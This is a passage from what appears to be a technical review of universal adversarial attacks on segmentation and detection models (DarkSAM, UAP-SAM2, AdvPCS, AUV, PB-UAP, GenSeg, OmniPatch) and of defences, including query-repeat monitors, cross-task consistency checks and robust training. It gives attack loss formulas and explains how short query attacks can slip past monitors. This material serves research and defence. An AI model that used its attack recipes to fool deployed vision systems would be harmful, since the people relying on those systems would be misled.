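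DarkSAM computed each pattern from 100 images with ε = 10 and tested it on 2,000 images from each dataset. A pattern made from SA-1B, SAM's training photographs, lowered mIoU under point prompts to below 1 on all four datasets, from starting values between 50.7 and 77.2. Patterns made from Cityscapes worked just as well on street scenes but lowered SAM's mIoU only to 22.2 on COCO, probably because street scenes are too similar to one another. Five older methods, adapted to produce a fixed pattern at the same ε, lowered SAM's mIoU by at most 13.2 points. Perturbation strength therefore can't explain DarkSAM's results, though it might explain those of some earlier universal attacks on detectors.

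The patterns transferred better between some prompt types than others. The table gives SAM's mIoU when the user's prompt type differs from the one used to compute the pattern, averaged over patterns from the four datasets.

| Test images | Point prompts, clean | Pattern made with boxes | Box prompts, clean | Pattern made with points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | 65.4 | 8.2 | 74.6 | 45.7 |
| COCO | 62.8 | 16.8 | 79.0 | 56.7 |
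| Cityscapes | 50.7 | 1.4 | 64.6 | 11.0 |
| SA-1B | 77.2 | 11.3 | 89.4 | 45.3 |

A box gives the model more information about the object than a point does, so the perturbation is less able to confuse the model. Using five points and five boxes for each training image largely solved the problem, and SAM then scored about 7 or less with either type of prompt.

The attack by Zhou and colleagues is white-box in the usual sense, because the attacker has SAM's weights and computes gradients through them. They call the setting "quasi-black-box" because the attacker has neither SAM's training data nor the users' images. They tested transfer between models mainly on HQ-SAM and PerSAM, two variants with the same ViT-B transformer backbone as the surrogate. For transfer to and from the larger ViT-L version, they show example images but no scores.

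### SAM 2: the memory restores the object

In SAM 2, the user typically prompts only the first frame. The model stores features from recent frames in a memory bank and combines them with the prompt to find the object in the current frame.

Existing attacks were much less effective against SAM 2. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Vanish into Thin Air* that DarkSAM cut SAM's accuracy on two video datasets by 98.25% on average, but SAM 2's by only 22.26%. A perturbation computed on the first frame and added to all later ones had little effect, even at ε = 32. Neither did adding noise to one frame in the middle of a video, because the stored features of clean frames still showed where the object was. Corrupting those stored features was more effective.

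The UAP-SAM2 attack trains one pattern on whole video sequences and combines three losses. The first pushes object pixels towards the background, much as in DarkSAM. The second moves the encoder's features away from those of the clean frame. The third drives apart the features of consecutive perturbed frames, so that the model's memory no longer matches the current frame. To cover unknown prompts, the attack divides each frame into regions and places a random prompt in each.

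With ε = 10, the pattern left three versions of SAM 2 with average video mIoUs of 34 to 49, depending on the version and the prompt type. That is well short of making objects "vanish into thin air". The attack again requires access to the model's public weights.

### AdvPCS: convincing SAM 3 that nothing is there

SAM 3 segments every object that matches a given phrase, a task its developers call promptable concept segmentation. A detector inside the model first predicts whether the concept appears in the frame. In September 2026, Zhou, Hu and colleagues published *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, which tested three older attacks on SAM 3. The mIoU fell along with the detector's confidence that the object was present, so the paper's own attack, AdvPCS, targets that confidence directly.

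The detector produces a global score r for whether the object is anywhere in the frame, and local scores z tied to particular places. The attack computes both for a text, a point and a box prompt, and minimises the sum of four losses, each averaged over frames:

- **Global:** (r_text − τ)² + (r_point − τ)² + (r_box − τ)²
- **Local:** (z_text − τ)² + (z_point − τ)² + 5 · (z_box − τ)²
- **Consistency:** the average of (p − p′)² over the three pairs of prompt types, where p and p′ are the local scores converted to probabilities
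- **Temporal:** cos(Δo′, Δo) + cos(Δm′, Δm)

The target τ is about −4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 1%. Box prompts get five times the weight because they were the hardest to attack. The consistency loss discourages a pattern that works for only some prompt types. It is zero when the probabilities for all three types are equal. If they are 0.1 for text, 0.1 for a point and 0.7 for a box, the loss is (0 + 0.36 + 0.36) / 3 = 0.24.

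The temporal loss compares how the model's memory changes from one frame to the next in the clean and perturbed videos. Δo is the change in the pointer that identifies the object, Δm is the change in the stored features, and the primes mark the perturbed video. Lowering the two cosines makes the memory change in a different direction than it would on clean video.

AdvPCS also trains against the prompts that are hardest to attack. A language model rewrites each text prompt in several ways, and the attacker tries points at the left, centre and right of the object and boxes enlarged by 15% and 30%. The attack keeps the prompt of each type that produces the strongest response from the detector.

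The training data came only from SA-CO, the dataset released with SAM 3. The image attack used 1,500 frames, and the video attack used 100 videos of 15 frames each, with ε = 10. On SA-CO images with text prompts, the average mIoU of three models fell from 78.42% to 3.96%. SAM 3 fell from 87.5% to 0.1%, SAM 3.1 from 72.7% to 0.6%, and the smaller EfficientSAM3 from 75.1% to 11.2%.

Those figures are for the prompt type and dataset on which the attack works best. The next table shows SAM 3's mIoU under all three prompt types.

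| Prompt | Test data | Images, clean | Images, attacked | Video, clean | Video, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | SA-CO | 87.5 | 0.1 | 68.5 | 0.0 |
| Point | YouTube-VOS | 74.2 | 0.1 | 85.3 | 6.3 |
| Point | MOSE | 78.9 | 0.8 | 69.1 | 8.2 |
| Point | DAVIS | 68.2 | 0.3 | 69.7 | 7.9 |
| Box | YouTube-VOS | 88.2 | 4.2 | 88.3 | 39.6 |
| Box | MOSE | 86.5 | 8.0 | 75.2 | 25.2 |
| Box | DAVIS | 88.0 | 4.0 | 88.1 | 41.1 |

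The image attack transferred well to new datasets under every prompt type. But on attacked video, SAM 3 kept a third to almost half of its accuracy when given a box prompt. Using five point prompts instead of one raised the average score on attacked video from 7.5 to 19.7. SAM 3 was the easiest of the three models to attack on DAVIS video with point prompts, where SAM 3.1 kept an mIoU of 39.1 and EfficientSAM3 kept 30.7.

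The new losses were hardly needed for text prompts, since UAP-SAM2, adapted to SAM 3, already lowered the SA-CO video score to 1.18. AdvPCS had a clearer lead across all seven rows of the table, where it lowered the average video score to 18.3, compared with 29.8 for UAP-SAM2.

Zhou and colleagues also applied the pattern computed on each model to the other models, using text prompts, and report that those models' accuracy fell as well. In further tests, the attack stayed strong across five groups of prompts of each type. The models in the cross-model tests are close relatives of SAM 3, and the researchers say that AdvPCS may not work on SAM, SAM 2 or conventional segmentation models. The attacker needs SAM 3's weights, which are public.

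### AUV: corrupting the first memory

*DarkSAM* and UAP-SAM2 focus largely on emptying the predicted mask. Shen, Liu and Ding (2026), in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, found that this can leave a trace of the object. A video model permanently stores the first frame's features and its raw mask values, taken before a cut-off decides which pixels belong to the mask. Even if no pixel passes the cut-off, the raw values can still be higher where the object is, and the model may later recover the object from them.

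Their attack, AUV, published in November 2026, therefore changes the stored features instead of the mask. For the first frame, it minimises

‖E′ − E₀‖² / n + exp( −10 · ‖E′ − E‖² / n )

where E′ is the memory entry under attack, E is the entry the correct mask would produce, E₀ is the entry an empty mask would produce, and n is the number of values in each. The first term pulls the memory towards "no object here". The second pushes it away from the correct entry and fades quickly once the two differ. It equals 1 when they are identical and about 0.05 when the mean squared difference is 0.3.

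For later frames, AUV targets the feature map the model produces by combining the current frame with its memory. This map normally peaks where the object is, and the attack flattens the peak by minimising the map's variance across positions. Dispersion reduction did much the same to image classifiers in 2019, but AUV flattens features that have already been combined with memory.

Shen and colleagues computed all patterns on SAM 3 with ε = 10 and the same training videos. The table gives results on DAVIS17 as J&F, a score out of 100 that averages how well the masks overlap and how well their outlines match. The user can also supply a full mask as the prompt.

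| Prompt | Clean | DarkSAM | UAP-SAM2 | AUV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 92.2 | 58.5 | 55.4 | 8.4 |
| Box | 89.1 | 52.5 | 47.4 | 7.6 |
| Point | 72.1 | 25.0 | 23.9 | 7.1 |

AUV also took effect sooner than UAP-SAM2 and lasted longer. With mask prompts, the score first fell to half its clean value or less after an average of 5.5% of the video under AUV, compared with 52.5% under UAP-SAM2. The score was that low in 89% of frames under AUV and 36% under UAP-SAM2.

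The perturbation in the table was trained with mask prompts alone, but it also transferred to point, box and text prompts, probably because the memory features barely change with the prompt. Features for the same object under different prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.98 or higher in the memory, but only 0.61 to 0.86 in the mask decoder. AUV may therefore not need an elaborate search for hard prompts, although the paper doesn't compare it with AdvPCS.

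Both parts of the loss were necessary. With mask prompts, SAM 3 still scored 26.2 against a pattern trained only on the first frame and 28.9 against one trained only on the later frames. The pattern trained on later frames lowered the score further, to 13.6, when the researchers left the first frame clean. Perhaps the model matches later frames to the stored first frame more easily when they all carry the same pattern.

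The attack weakened sharply below ε = 6, with the DAVIS17 score rising from 18.1 at ε = 6 to 55.6 at ε = 4. On MOSEv2, a harder dataset, the score was oddly lower at ε = 4 (21.0) than at ε = 10 (24.6). Objects in MOSEv2 often leave the scene, and a model may get credit for returning nothing while they are gone, which may keep the score from falling very low.

AUV also lowered SAM 2.1's score from 89.0 to 12.1 and the score of Cutie, an unrelated video model, from 87.9 to 18.3. The researchers optimised a new pattern on each model, so these results show that the method is general but not that one pattern transfers between models. Shen and colleagues state that AUV needs white-box access only to compute the pattern.

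### PB-UAP: ordinary segmentation models

Researchers also returned to models that label every pixel and take no prompt. In *PB-UAP*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a fixed pattern with three losses. The first raises the classification error at each pixel, with different weights for pixels that are already wrong and those that are still right, though the paper contradicts itself on which group gets the larger weight. The second moves the model's final output away from its output on the clean image. The third changes the image's coarse, low-frequency content. They reason that neighbouring pixels of one class share this content, which helps these models smooth over a perturbation. DarkSAM, by an overlapping group of authors, instead protects the coarse content.

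With ε = 10, PB-UAP lowered the mIoU of six model and backbone combinations on Pascal VOC from clean scores of 53.5–71.6 to 9.7–18.8. The best competing perturbations lowered it to 24–50. On Cityscapes, PB-UAP lowered the mIoU of the same six combinations to 3.2–8.7.

These scores come from patterns computed with full access to the model under attack. Song and colleagues also report strong transfer between PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab, but every model in that test had a MobileNet backbone. The test therefore did not measure transfer between different backbones, and changing the backbone had weakened the transfer of image-specific perturbations most.

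### GenSeg: new datasets and new tasks

In 2024, Zhang, Shi and colleagues, in *GenSeg*, trained a generator that produces a separate perturbation for each image in one pass. What is universal here is the generator, which can attack semantic, instance and panoptic segmentation. (Panoptic segmentation combines the other two, labelling every pixel and also separating individual objects.)

Training uses a standard ResNet-50 to extract features and the correct masks for the training images, but no segmentation model. One loss moves each pixel's features away from their clean values, concentrating on pixels whose features have moved least. The other pushes pixels' features away from the average for their own class and pulls the averages of different classes together, so that classes such as "road" and "building" become harder to tell apart.

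With ε = 8 and a generator trained on Pascal VOC, seven models trained on the same dataset lost 46 to 56 points of mIoU. Mask2Former with a Swin-T transformer backbone fell from 82.1 to 25.9, so an attack based on ResNet-50 features can transfer to a very different network. The rival attacks transferred far less, but they ran for only five steps. Given more steps, image-specific attacks do better on at least one of these models, PSPNet with ResNet-101. GenSeg reduced its mIoU to 30.5, while the dynamic scale attack, SegTrans and FSPGD reduced it to between 16 and 22 in their own papers.

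Zhang and colleagues then tested generators on victim models trained on other datasets. These models lost 28% to 46% of their mIoU, compared with about 70% for PSPNet and DeepLabV3, both with ResNet-50, when the generator was trained on Pascal VOC and tested on the same dataset. ADE20K, which has 150 classes, was the best source of training images and, as with DarkSAM, varied images made the attack more general.

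In the last test, they trained a generator for panoptic segmentation on Cityscapes and used it against semantic segmentation models on other datasets. Comparing those results with the ones for a semantic segmentation generator trained on Cityscapes shows roughly how much the change of task weakened the attack. The figures are the percentage of mIoU lost.

| Victim | Test data | Semantic generator | Panoptic generator |
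|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | Pascal VOC | 28.5 | 26.3 |
| DeepLabV3 | Pascal VOC | 35.8 | 21.9 |
| PSPNet | ADE20K | 28.4 | 16.0 |
| DeepLabV3 | ADE20K | 29.4 | 17.4 |

Changing the dataset weakened the attack on Pascal VOC more than changing the task did. The panoptic generator also reduced the average precision of two instance segmentation models by 18% to 24%. This is an easy test of cross-task transfer, because panoptic segmentation already includes both of the other tasks. The experiments did not include detectors.

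### OmniPatch: one patch for two kinds of network

In *OmniPatch*, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026) confine the perturbation to a visible patch of 200 by 200 pixels, or 1.9% of a Cityscapes image. They first train the patch on SegFormer, a transformer, because earlier work suggested that transformers are especially vulnerable to patches. They then add PIDNet-S, a convolutional model, and penalise updates for which the two models' gradients point in different directions.

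The attack uses the same patch in every image but varies its position. SegFormer's predictions were most uncertain for poles, so the attack places the patch on or near a pole, at a spot where the model's predictions are especially uncertain.

| Model | Role | Clean mIoU | Random patch | OmniPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | Surrogate | 74.3 | 74.3 | 67.8 |
| PIDNet-S | Surrogate | 87.0 | 86.5 | 73.0 |
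| PIDNet-M | Victim | 86.8 | 86.2 | 73.9 |
| PIDNet-L | Victim | 90.4 | 90.0 | 75.3 |
| BiSeNetV1 | Victim | 71.5 | 70.6 | 64.1 |
| BiSeNetV2 | Victim | 69.1 | 68.5 | 60.4 |

The attacker needs full access to both surrogates and none to the victims. But all four victims are convolutional, and two are larger versions of a surrogate. The only transformer tested is SegFormer, which is a surrogate, and its performance dropped the least. The results therefore support transfer to unseen convolutional models but not to unseen transformers.

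Much of the effect depended on the patch's position. The patch lowered PIDNet-M's score by 12.9 points in the chosen spot, but by 4.9 in the centre of the image. An attacker with a printed patch could not move it for every frame, and Aggarwal and colleagues have not tested the patch outside simulation.

### Public weights instead of queries

None of these attacks uses queries to the victim model to build its perturbation. That may matter little for the Segment Anything models, because anyone can download their weights. An attacker targeting a service that runs an unmodified SAM 3 could compute an AdvPCS or AUV pattern on a downloaded copy and use it without any test queries. If the company running the service has retrained the model or built its own, the attacker has to rely on the pattern transferring, and there is much less evidence that it does.

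The results also don't show that an attacker limited to queries could find such a pattern. DarkSAM computes its gradients from 100 images with ten prompts each, so scoring one candidate pattern on the same data would take 1,000 masks. A random search like DUAttack's, which tries two candidates at each of 1,000 steps, would need two million masks.

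## 2022 to 2026: defences against few-query and cross-task attacks

Attackers who can't download a model's weights usually need to query it for feedback, and their queries are all versions of one photograph. A service can therefore look for near-duplicates among the images it receives. It can also compare two models' outputs on the same image, or train its models to withstand perturbations.

### Watching for repeated images

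*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced the idea of looking for sequences of very similar queries. Its monitor compares each new image with the same user's recent ones. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that this monitor took 52 to 54 queries on average to raise its first alarm on a classifier of small photographs, so an attack limited to 20 queries would end before that point.

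Blacklight, their own monitor, stores a short fingerprint of every image from every user:

1. Round each colour value to a coarse scale with steps of 50, so that most faint changes disappear.
2. Write all the values in one long row and take every stretch of 50 neighbouring values.
3. Turn each stretch into a number with a one-way hash function. The function also uses a secret random value, so outsiders can't predict the result.
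4. Keep the top 50 numbers as the fingerprint.
5. Raise an alarm if more than 25 of them also appear in the fingerprint of an earlier image.

Long attacks such as the Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack are easy to catch this way. Late in a run, its queries differ from the last accepted image only in a patch of about 18 by 18 pixels. A 500 by 400 pixel image has 600,000 colour values and almost as many stretches. The patch touches about 1,850 of these stretches, or 0.3%, so the fingerprint hardly changes.

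Li and colleagues ran five query attacks on four image classifiers, and Blacklight detected every run. Detection took an average of 2 to 7 queries for four of the attacks and 19 to 48 for the fifth, which starts from a different photograph and approaches the original slowly. When the service refused every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images.

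### Why five queries are harder to catch than 3,500

Whether a monitor catches a short attack depends on how reliably it recognises a single repeated image. Suppose it recognises each repeat with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. It will almost certainly catch an attack of 3,500 queries, but it will catch one of 20 queries only 62% of the time and one of five only 19% of the time. If the probability is 95%, it will almost always catch even the five-query attack.

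Li and colleagues simulated shorter attacks by keeping only evenly spaced queries from their recorded runs. With 50 queries left, Blacklight detected 89% to 100% of the runs, depending on the attack. With ten left, it detected 100%, 95% and 91% of the runs for three of the attacks, but only 48% and 31% for the other two. They also simulated an attacker who knew the classifier's exact gradients and used projected gradient descent. That attack took about three queries, and Blacklight detected it 81% of the time.

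The last test comes closest to the surrogate-guided attacks of 2022 and 2023 in number of queries, but its queries are successive steps of one attack. BASES and EBAD finish a whole attack on the surrogates before each query, so the images they send may resemble one another less than those in the test, or more if each run starts from the previous result.

A monitor also needs an earlier image to compare with. BASES often succeeded with its first perturbation, and a service that had never received the original photograph would have had nothing to compare it with. EBAD is easier to detect this way because its attacker first sends the clean photograph to choose an object.

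Newer monitors recognise repeats after fewer queries. *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to give similar features to all altered versions of a photograph. If a new image's features are too close to those of an earlier one, the service can return its stored answer to the earlier image, so the attacker learns nothing new. Across five datasets and seven attacks, the monitor detected 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five.

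False alarms may be the harder problem. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, point out that stills from a surveillance camera look nearly identical, as an attacker's queries do. Their monitor collects similar images and checks whether the model's scores for them are correlated over time. Scores from an attack should be, because the attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers. In their tests, the monitor detected up to 100% of attacks and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless sequences, compared with 42% for an earlier monitor.

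They assume that the scores of harmless frames are independent, which seems doubtful for a detector. As a car drives towards a camera, the detector's confidence in it may rise steadily for many frames. Even with a false-alarm rate of 6%, a service that checks 10,000 harmless sequences a day could raise 600 false alarms.

Both Wang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues report that researchers have found ways to evade several earlier monitors.

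All these results come from image classifiers. No one appears to have published a test of a query monitor on a detection or segmentation service, or against BASES or EBAD. The 99% figure for five queries is encouraging, but it comes from attacks that change the image in small steps.

### Detecting one attacked image

A service could also examine each image on its own. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) used four black-box attacks to make a classifier label cats as dogs, then measured how well the images withstood JPEG compression, an automatic check and human inspection. The attacks were Square Attack, two versions of SimBA, and their own method, ECLIPSE.

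The automatic check analyses an image's frequency spectrum, which separates coarse shapes from fine texture, and scores how likely the image is to have been attacked. Its accuracy is measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the human test, 127 people rated how altered each image looked. The last column of the table gives the share of ratings that were "not altered" or "slightly visible".

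| Attack | "Dog" score fell by less than 0.05 after JPEG | AUC of the spectrum check | Looked unaltered or nearly so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 0.96 | 8.9% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 0.63 | 27.2% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 0.73 | 82.3% |
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 0.50 | 62.6% |

Square Attack was the easiest to detect, both for the program and for people. This matters for object detectors because the Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack uses similar squares, though Panebianco and colleagues tested only a classifier. Compression lowered the "dog" score by a median of about 0.5 for Square Attack and both versions of SimBA, but by only 0.15 for ECLIPSE, so ECLIPSE typically kept most of its effect. In their conclusion, they report an 89% success rate for ECLIPSE after compression, but they counted every image whose "dog" score fell by less than 0.3 as a success. The attack stops once the score passes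 0.5, so some of those images may have ended up barely above 0.2.

The spectrum check could not distinguish ECLIPSE images from clean ones, but ECLIPSE needed a median of 8,125 queries, which could make the attack conspicuous in a query log. The researchers also trained the check separately on examples of each attack, an advantage a real defender would lack.

### Comparing edges across tasks

Systems that run several models on each image can check whether the outputs are consistent. Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, used a network that segments a street scene and estimates depth. The outline of a car should appear as an edge in the photograph, the label map and the depth map. Their check extracts the edges from all three, measures the similarity of each pair, and flags an attack if at least two of the three similarities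 are unusually low.

They set the thresholds so that 5% of clean images would cause a false alarm. The table gives the percentage of perturbed images the check caught at each perturbation strength.

| Perturbation | Dataset | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack on segmentation | KITTI | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 |
| Gradient attack on segmentation | Cityscapes | 37 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
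| Attack on both tasks that also preserves edges | Cityscapes | 38 | 83 | 99 | 100 |
| Random noise | Cityscapes | 49 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

The check works well against strong perturbations, but at ε = 4 and below, an attack on KITTI images could badly damage the network's output and usually escape detection. Klingner and colleagues suggest robust training against these weaker perturbations. They also warn that the check may miss changes to a small part of the image, since it compares edges over the whole scene.

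Neither attacking both tasks nor adding a term to keep the edges consistent gave the attacker an advantage. Klingner and colleagues conclude that even an attacker who knows everything about the check can't easily fool it. The evidence is limited, because the attack optimised a smooth substitute for the real check and they report only two settings of the extra term.

The last row of the table shows that the check reacts to noise in general. A grainy picture taken at night might set it off without any attacker, although a warning could still be useful if the noise also spoils the network's output. The 5% false alarm rate would also be a problem, because the network processes 20 images per second, which amounts to one false alarm per second on average.

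### Comparing boxes with masks

Chen and colleagues, who measured transfer among 11 driving models in 2026, used those models to build a simpler check. It compares a detector's boxes with the objects found by an instance segmentation model. Two objects match if they have the same label and their boxes have an IoU above 0.5. If M is the number of matches, and N_det and N_seg are the numbers of objects each model reports, the consistency score is

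C = 2 · C_det · C_seg / (C_det + C_seg), where C_det = M / N_det and C_seg = M / N_seg

Suppose the detector returns ten objects, the segmentation model returns eight, and six match. Then C_det is 0.6, C_seg is 0.75 and C is 0.67. Now suppose an attack makes the detector return 40 objects, while the segmentation model still returns eight and only four match. C falls to 0.17. The check raises an alarm when C is below a chosen threshold.

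For untargeted attacks on one model at ε = 16, the AUC was above 85% for all 30 pairs of models and reached 99.9% for the best pairs. Chen and colleagues also printed a stop sign designed to fool the detector and drove a test vehicle towards it. The detector failed at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found the sign, and the check recorded the attack.

The attacker then had full access to both models. One attack raised both models' losses, and another also rewarded perturbations that made the two models' proposals similar.

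| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmentation model only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Both models | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Both models, rewarding agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

Even under the joint attack, the two models usually made different mistakes. When the second version put nearly all its weight on agreement between the models, the AUC was still about 0.95, but the defender would have to raise the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the plain joint attack's average score of 0.34 but miss the average of 0.52 for the attack that rewards agreement. Raising the threshold produces more false alarms on clean images.

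These attacks disturb every object in the scene, but an attack on one object changes C much less. If both models report the same ten objects and an attack changes one label in the detector's output, nine still match and C is 0.90, almost the same as the average for clean images. If the attack makes both models call the same car a traffic light, as the joint attack of 2023 tried to do, all ten match and C stays at 1. The stop sign test suggests that the check can catch an attack on one object, perhaps because few other objects were in view. Chen and colleagues report no tests of attacks designed to cause the same chosen error in both models. A separate alarm for each unmatched object would help when only the detector's label changes, but not when both models make the same error.

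### The puzzle of the shared backbone

The best pairs for detecting attacks were models with similar designs and the same type of backbone, such as Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, both with ResNet-50. Perturbations also transfer most easily within these pairs. This is surprising, since a second model that the attack can't fool should make the attack easier to detect.

Chen and colleagues explain that the attack also damages the second model's output but causes different errors there, so the two outputs hardly match. If the second model has a different backbone, however, it still finds many real objects, and some of them may match what the first model still gets right.

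The models' agreement on clean images probably explains part of the result too. Similar models agree more closely when there is no attack, which makes a drop in consistency easier to detect. Pairs that include Mask2Former start from a lower score because it predicts many false objects.

After an attack on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, Mask R-CNN with the same backbone kept an mAP of only 1.5, so a car's alarm would detect the problem but neither model would give usable output. Mask R-CNN kept an mAP of 7.1 after an attack on RetinaNet with a PVT backbone. That is still poor, but the difference is a reason a designer might accept a slightly less sensitive alarm in exchange for a backup that fails less completely.

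The table above evidently describes this second pair, whose backbones differ, so it doesn't show how well the recommended pairs resist an attack on both models. A shared backbone might make it easier for an attacker to cause the same errors in both.

### Robust training and its cost

Adversarial training aims to keep the output correct under attack rather than detect the attack, but it usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Chen and colleagues tested a related method, RobustDet, on Faster R-CNN. RobustDet adds a small network that estimates whether an image has been attacked and adjusts the detector's filters accordingly.

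In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained the same small network for segmentation on Cityscapes, with and without attacked images. In the table, detector scores are mAP at ε = 16 and segmentation scores are mIoU at ε = 4. The attacker had access to the model's weights in every case.

| Model | Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
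| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 30.2 | 0.18 |
| Faster R-CNN | RobustDet | 19.8 | 6.2 |
| Segmentation network | Ordinary | 48.6 | 5.0 |
| Segmentation network | Adversarial | 42.0 | 17.1 |
| Segmentation network | Adversarial, with depth as a second task | 43.3 | 19.5 |

RobustDet reduced the detector's accuracy on clean images by a third, and under attack the detector's output was still close enough to the correct answer on only 19% of images, by the threshold that Chen and colleagues use for consistency. They write that better training settings might improve both scores. RobustDet ran at 11 images per second, compared with 20 for the check that uses two ordinary models. The segmentation network had a better trade-off, losing 6.6 points on clean images and gaining 12 under attack, though against a smaller perturbation.

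Robust models are much harder to attack without access to their weights. BASES rarely fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and a robust PSPNet kept most of its accuracy under the dynamic scale attack. The results in the table may therefore understate the protection these models offer an operator worried mainly about attackers without the weights.

Djilani and colleagues found that the type of robust training matters more than the size of the model. BASES succeeded on only 1.0% to 1.4% of images against four large classifiers trained with extensive data augmentation, and the bigger versions did no better than the smaller ones. Another defence combined a robust classifier with an ordinary one to recover accuracy on clean images. It ranked second on a public leaderboard for robustness to attacks that use the model's weights, but seven black-box attacks, including BASES, fooled it more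 often than some models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary classifier resembled the attackers' surrogate models. A detector built this way could have the same weakness, but they tested only classifiers.

### Does learning several tasks make a model more robust?

The last row of the table above hints at a cheaper option, which is to train one network on more tasks. Mao and colleagues argue that this makes the network harder to attack. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the average loss over M tasks. The best direction for one task may be a poor one for another, so the gradients partly cancel. If the tasks' gradients are equally large and each pair has correlation ρ, their formula for the network's vulnerability to small perturbations reduces to

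vulnerability ∝ √( (1 + (M − 1) · ρ) / M )

With four tasks, the vulnerability is half that of a single task if the tasks are unrelated (ρ = 0), 79% of it if ρ = 0.5, and equal to it if ρ = 1. The formula describes attacks on all tasks at once, so it does not show that any one task becomes harder to attack alone.

Mao and colleagues tested single-task attacks using 11 tasks on indoor photographs, such as segmentation, depth estimation and edge detection. They trained a network for each of the 110 combinations of a main task and a helper task. At ε = 4, the helper task improved the main task's performance under attack in 90 of the 110 cases, and the average improvement across all 110 was about 10%.

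That is a relative gain on scores that are already very low. On Cityscapes, adding image reconstruction as a second task raised the segmentation network's mIoU under a 100-step attack from 10.2 to 11.2, compared with 48.6 on clean images. The effect also depended heavily on which task was added. Adding segmentation improved one depth task by 59% under attack, while adding shading prediction made another depth task 17% worse.

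In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2022), Ghamizi and colleagues disputed the general claim. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the paper, each task's vulnerability matters more than the number of tasks or the correlation between them, and adding a vulnerable task can make the whole model easier to attack.

The formula leaves room for this objection because it assumes that all the gradients are equally large. If two unrelated tasks have gradients of length 1 and 3, the average gradient typically has a length of √(1² + 3²) / 2, or about 1.6, so adding the second task makes the network more vulnerable than it was with the first task alone. Similarly, Mao and colleagues found that the joint gradient grew when they added depth estimation to a network for indoor scenes, which they attribute to the large range of depth values.
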